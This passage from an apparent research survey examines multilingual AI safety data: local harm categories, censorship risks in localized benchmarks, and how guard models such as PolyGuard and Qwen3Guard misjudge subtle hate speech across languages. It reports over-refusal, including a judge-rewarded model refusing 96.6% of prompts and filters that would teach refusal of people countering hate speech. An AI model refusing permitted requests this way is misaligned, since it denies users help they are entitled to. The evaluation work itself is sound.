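All three models did better on the prompts that native speakers wrote than on the general ones. The writers had to produce safe and unsafe prompts on purpose, which probably made many of the prompts easy to tell apart. Local subject matter alone evidently doesn't make these models perform worse.

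The scores for things not to do are far lower, even in English, so translation isn't the main cause. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because this measure tends to be lower when fewer items are harmful, and the researchers counted "sensitive" prompts as safe. But the judgments are also difficult, and the annotators often disagreed. Some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe, while others did not. More training examples won't give a model the correct answer to a question on which local people are divided.

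### Whether severe harms need local categories

One objection to this work is that the most serious harms, such as those from weapons and suicide methods, are the same everywhere. On this view, a developer could translate the English categories for these harms and treat local taboos as less urgent.

The objection is probably right about weapons. XL-SafetyBench and IndoSafety don't report separate results for weapons, and neither gives any reason to think a request to build a bomb needs a different category in Indonesia. Good translations and tests in more languages should cover most of this risk.

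The category of self-harm and dangerous advice is less universal than it looks. Half of its subcategories in XL-SafetyBench are local, including a false claim in Türkiye that oleander cures cancer and the practice in Indonesia of chaining people with mental illness. To identify such harms, a model needs information about the particular remedy or practice, as well as the general principle that poisoning is harmful. The category still had the lowest average attack success rate in the benchmark, at 40.7%, compared with 47.6% for hate and discrimination.

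Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which GPT-OSS-20B told users in Hausa that toxic local products were safe for people. The same model almost never gave harmful answers to RefusEU's requests, but its ability to refuse openly criminal requests didn't help it with a question that sounded harmless and required local knowledge.

Chinese tests offer weaker evidence. Mustafa and Wu compare FLAMES, a benchmark that includes Chinese values such as harmony, with two simpler Chinese benchmarks. ChatGPT failed on 53% of FLAMES prompts but only 1.6% and 3.1% of prompts in the other two. They take this as a sign that models struggle with local values. But FLAMES prompts are also more adversarial, and XL-SafetyBench, which used disguised prompts for both kinds of harm, found a gap of only about one point.

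The severity of a harm does not determine how much it needs local examples. A developer with little money could translate the prompts about weapons and pay native speakers to write examples about dangerous remedies, fraud and hate speech, where the words and details vary most.

### When local rules count legitimate speech as harm

Local categories can also bring censorship into safety data. IndoSafety treats any support for regional separatism as harmful and expects a model to refuse. That would include a peaceful argument for independence as well as a call for violence. For discrimination and sensitive information, the judge's questions include whether publishing the reply could violate government policy or law. An accurate account of official misconduct could fail this test if the government wanted to suppress it.

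XL-SafetyBench's political subcategories for the United Arab Emirates include speculation about succession and narratives about limited voting rights, which would be ordinary subjects for journalists in many countries. The requests may ask for false stories, and refusing those could be reasonable. But a model trained on the category name alone might learn to avoid the whole subject.

But local people don't always share their government's position. The list for Türkiye includes denial of the Armenian genocide as a form of hate, although the Turkish government rejects the term "genocide". Native speakers with some independence from their government can identify harms that an official list would leave out.

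SEA-SafeguardBench also uses majority votes, so if three of four annotators find a text offensive, it can label the text unsafe even if the fourth belongs to the minority that the text defends. The "sensitive" label helps only when there is no majority. The benchmark counts sensitive prompts as safe but sensitive replies as harmful, so a user may ask for criticism of the Thai monarchy, but a model that provides it could be marked down. Tasawong and colleagues point out that such criticism is legal in Thailand, although insulting the royal family is not.

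Using an outside standard doesn't avoid the problem. ADL acknowledges that it applied a Western framework for identifying antisemitism to the Persian replies, and people disagree about where criticism of Israel becomes antisemitic. SafetyBench, another benchmark, dropped its category of sensitive topics because the Chinese and English answers to political questions differed systematically. This avoids choosing a side but leaves those topics untested.

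The cultural part of XL-SafetyBench suggests a better approach to legal risks. It gives a model credit for recognizing that an act could break a local law, and doesn't require it to refuse. Telling a traveler that a joke about a ruler could lead to arrest is useful even if the law is unjust. Training replies could give similar warnings and save refusals for requests that would help someone hurt another person.

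Developers also need to check whether local safety training makes models refuse harmless questions. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed measure this systematically. IndoSafety doesn't, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning made Sailor2 refuse more harmless questions about religion or regional politics. A test could follow the example of SEA-SafeguardBench, for which native speakers wrote safe and unsafe prompts on the same topics. It could pair a request to incite violence against a separatist region with a question about why its residents want independence. The dataset could also keep each annotator's label so that developers can see where people disagree.

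## How well automatic judges read other languages

In most synthetic pipelines, a guard model or model judge decides whether a request enters the training data, even when a native speaker wrote the request and it depends on a local insult. Current judges recognize open violence, sexual content and insults fairly well in many languages. They are worse at recognizing hateful speech that contains no offensive words, especially in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. They also label a lot of harmless speech as harmful, including in English.

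### How a judge's errors reach the training data

Suppose a pipeline generates 1,000 harmful prompts in English and 1,000 in another language, and keeps those that its judge labels harmful. If the judge recognizes 95% of the English prompts and 60% of the others, the pipeline keeps 950 in English and 600 in the other language. Indirectly worded prompts are probably lost more often, because they are harder to recognize. The table assumes that 200 of every 1,000 prompts use a euphemism, an allusion or a local insult.

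| Wording | Generated in each language | Kept in English | Kept in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 800 | 784 | 560 |
| Indirect | 200 | 166 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 600 |

Indirect prompts make up 17% of the English dataset but less than 7% of the other dataset. Generating more prompts until both have 950 wouldn't fix this, since the other dataset would still contain only about 63 indirect prompts.

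Requiring two judges to agree that a prompt is harmful, as RefusEU did for its requests, can wrongly discard more harmful prompts than using one judge. If each judge recognizes 60% of harmful prompts and their mistakes are independent, only 36% of those prompts pass both. If each recognizes 95%, about 90% pass.

Some pipelines sort prompts into harmful and harmless sets instead of discarding them. If the judge mistakes a harmful prompt for a harmless one, the prompt gets a helpful reply, and the example trains the model to comply. The opposite mistake pairs a harmless prompt with a refusal.

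Skipping the filter can make models less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study of multilingual models trained on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 percentage points because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Removing those refusals made the increase smaller.

### Subtle harm in 28 languages

In *RTP-LX* (2024), de Wynter, Watts and colleagues tested whether language models can grade toxic text in 28 languages. Professional translators adapted 1,000 English prompts from Reddit to each language, replacing American references where they could. For the languages other than English, the team also collected 50 to 100 prompts that contain no profanity, relate to the local culture and are hard to translate into English.

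Human annotators scored the prompts for overall toxicity and seven specific harms, such as violence and bias. Ten models then did the same in May 2024. Llama Guard matched the human scores more often than any other language model in the test, but it fell almost to last place once the researchers corrected for chance agreement. The correction matters because if 90% of prompts don't mention self-harm, a model that always answers "none" is right 90% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo did best on the corrected measure, though it still agreed with people less than they agreed with one another.

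The models detected violence, sexual content and insults, but had difficulty with microaggressions, bias and attacks on identity. They also tended to score a harm as either absent or explicit, so they overlooked text that is harmful only in context. Word lists would do no better with such text. A standard list of offensive words matched only 24% of the toxic prompts and even fewer of the culture-specific ones.

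These models are now old, and several were built mainly for English. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) ran 11 recent classification models on an expanded version of the same benchmark, with annotators from 38 locales. They compared each model with a predictor that ignores the text and uses only the frequency of each toxicity score in that locale. On a scale where 0 equals that predictor and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.07, and several scored well below 0. However, the benchmark has five toxicity levels, so a model loses points for confusing mildly toxic text with very toxic text. A low-scoring model might still separate harmful from harmless text reasonably well.

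The human labels also varied between locales. Šuppa and Kopčan found that the local toxicity score differed from the English one for 54% of the prompts they compared. Some of these differences may be a single level, and some may come from the choice of annotators. Even so, the figure is a reason to be careful with the common shortcut of labeling the English text and copying the label to every translation.

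### The data behind PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained guard models for 17 languages on 1.91 million samples. Of these, 1.47 million (77%) came from machine translation of an English safety dataset, and the rest were real conversations between people and chatbots. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o assigned harm categories to the English samples, a third model helped settle disagreements, and the translations kept the English samples' labels. GPT-4o alone labeled the real conversations because Llama Guard performed poorly on multilingual text.

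Human annotators checked 50 samples per language. They rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average and nearly always gave the English text and its translation the same safety label (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This is decent evidence that translation preserved the harm, although seeing both versions together made the annotators more likely to give them matching labels. Agreement between annotators was only 0.46, so they often disagreed about whether a text was harmful. None of these figures measures how well the automatic labels match the human ones.

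Real conversations may be more useful per sample than translations. On a group of outside multilingual benchmarks, the Qwen-based PolyGuard scored 74.6 whether it trained only on conversations or only on translations, although there were more than three times as many translations. On PolyGuard's own benchmark, it scored 85.0 with translations and 64.7 with conversations, but that benchmark consists of translations from the same English source as the training data. The smallest PolyGuard, however, did better with translations on every group of tests.

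Alibaba's Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages, but relatively few of them have much safety data. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) states that nearly half of the model's 1.19 million training samples are in Chinese or English. Another 11 languages account for most of the rest, and all the others make up 5.6%, or about 67,000 samples. The developers used machine translation to add 15 languages, so most of the 119 probably have no safety examples and depend on what the base model learned in general training. The report doesn't give the total share of translated data, but it would be about half if everything outside Chinese and English was translated.

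Several Qwen models voted on the labels. Their combined labels had an F1 score above 90 against a set of human labels, but the report doesn't break this down by language.

Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" label for text whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. To create it, the developers trained a strict classifier and a lenient one on half of the data and ran both on the other half, then swapped the halves. They labeled text "controversial" when the two classifiers disagreed. The label therefore marks cases that are borderline under one set of training labels, which aren't necessarily the cases people in Thailand and Germany would disagree about.

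A judge has even more influence when its verdict serves as the reward in training. Zhao and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model only for producing text that Qwen3Guard labeled safe. With written reasoning turned off, the model's refusal rate on a mostly harmful set of prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. A second reward that also valued helpfulness and penalized refusals reduced the rate to 5.3%. But one other judge then rated 98.1% of the model's replies safe, while another rated only 86.5% safe.

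### Hatred without offensive words

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested both families of guard models on HateCheck and its multilingual version, which cover 11 languages. Native-speaking experts wrote or validated the sentences. One group of sentences is hateful but contains no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The other is harmless but resembles hate speech, for example by quoting a hateful claim to condemn it. The table gives results for PolyGuard and the largest Qwen3Guard, counting only "unsafe" as a flag.

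| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

A pipeline that used Qwen3Guard to filter 1,000 hateful sentences like these would keep about 914 in English but 366 in Arabic. PolyGuard would keep 841 in Arabic, but it would also label 690 of 1,000 harmless look-alikes as harmful. If the pipeline then paired those look-alikes with refusals, it would train a model to refuse people who quote hate speech to argue against it.

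In Hindi, the two guard models' verdicts had almost nothing to do with whether a sentence was hateful. Qwen3Guard flagged 23% of the hateful sentences and 20% of the harmless ones, and PolyGuard flagged 60% and 57%. Developers need to measure both how many hateful sentences a model misses and how many harmless ones it flags, because both models flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, which would look like a success on its own.

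Changing the threshold wouldn't help much. In English, the AUC for separating hateful from harmless sentences was 0.84 for Qwen3Guard and 0.87 for PolyGuard. Both scored 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54, close to chance, in Hindi. On a comparable measure, individual native speakers scored 0.99 in English, 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

A larger judge doesn't solve the problem either. From the smallest Qwen3Guard to the largest, AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi, while the average for the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The Hindi text was in Latin script, which may explain part of the Hindi result, since machine translation normally produces Hindi in its own script. Latin script can't explain the result for Arabic, which is among PolyGuard's training languages.

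This test uses guard models to judge hateful statements, but they are meant to judge requests to a chatbot and its replies. The hateful sentences come from only about 20 templates per language, and some labels are open to dispute. In French, the human annotators labeled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful, and all three guard models matched or exceeded the annotators' score. All three authors also have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops the kind of behavior-based detection the paper favors. But they used public test sets and openly licensed models, so others can check the numbers.

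What counts as harmful also changes the results. On RTP-LX, the smallest Qwen3Guard model averaged an F1 score of 37.5 across 30 less-covered languages when only "unsafe" counted as harmful. Counting "controversial" as well raised this to 72.2. But Sabadin and colleagues found that the same setting flagged 78–85% of the harmless HateCheck sentences, which resemble toxic text, in ten of the 11 languages.

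Some false alarms come from translation. *Aya Model* (2024) describes an experiment with English sentence beginnings chosen because an automatic scorer, Perspective API, had rated them non-toxic. After translation, the same scorer rated more of them toxic in some languages. One possible reason is word order, since the first half of a Korean sentence may contain words that come later in English.

### Where judges agree with people

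Automatic judges do better when the text is easy to classify. The RefusEU audit confirmed every refusal it checked in 12 European languages, but refusals are easy to recognize. Many of the German answers that a guard model had labeled unsafe turned out not to be dangerous.

The best evidence on openly toxic prompts again comes from RTP-LX, which human annotators labeled. With "controversial" counted as harmful, the largest Qwen3Guard had F1 scores between 88 and 92 in English, Chinese, Arabic, Spanish, French, Italian, Japanese and Russian. It scored 75 in Indonesian and averaged 84 across 30 other languages. Its Arabic score is high here but low on HateCheck, which suggests that the judge can read Arabic but relies heavily on explicit wording.

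F1 overstates how good a judge is when most of the test prompts are harmful. If 80% of the prompts are toxic, a judge that flags every prompt gets an F1 of 89. The RTP-LX scores are therefore better evidence that Qwen3Guard catches toxic text than that it avoids flagging harmless text.

PolyGuard also scores well on translated requests for harmful help. On MultiJail, its Qwen-based version had an F1 score of about 94 in English and 86 in other languages. However, GPT-4o supplied the correct labels, so these scores measure agreement between two models. In the Aya Red-teaming study, GPT-4 ranked models in the same order as native speakers did but missed much of the harm. A judge with that weakness would be a poor filter for individual examples.

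### Checking a judge in each language

A pipeline can also keep only the examples its judge is confident about, but a confidence threshold chosen on English data may not work in other languages. Šuppa and Kopčan set thresholds so that about 5% of the answers a model accepted in English would be wrong. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the error rates in German and French were between 7.8% and 12.4%. On a second test, sorting requests to a voice assistant, errors stayed closer to the target but the models accepted fewer answers. One model accepted 46.8% of its answers in English and 10.8% in Swahili. Neither test concerns safety, but a filter for refusal data could fail in either way, letting in more wrong labels or discarding most of the examples.

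Another option is to translate each example into English before judging it. Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that this works better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. Translation should work for global harms such as burglary, but it is riskier for local insults such as *yahudi-sefat*, whose insulting meaning can be lost.

Whichever method a developer chooses, native speakers need to check enough examples to distinguish real differences between languages from chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages in which the judge's true error rate was 10% in each. With 50 examples per language, the best and worst languages differed by an average of 12.9 percentage points by chance alone. Detecting one language that is 10 points worse takes about 200 examples per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. PolyGuard's check of 50 samples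 per language could therefore reveal only large failures. Since harmful and harmless examples need separate checks, a developer would need about 400 human labels per language to find a 10-point weakness on either kind. The examples should be drawn before the judge filters the data, because a sample taken afterward would leave out those it wrongly removed.
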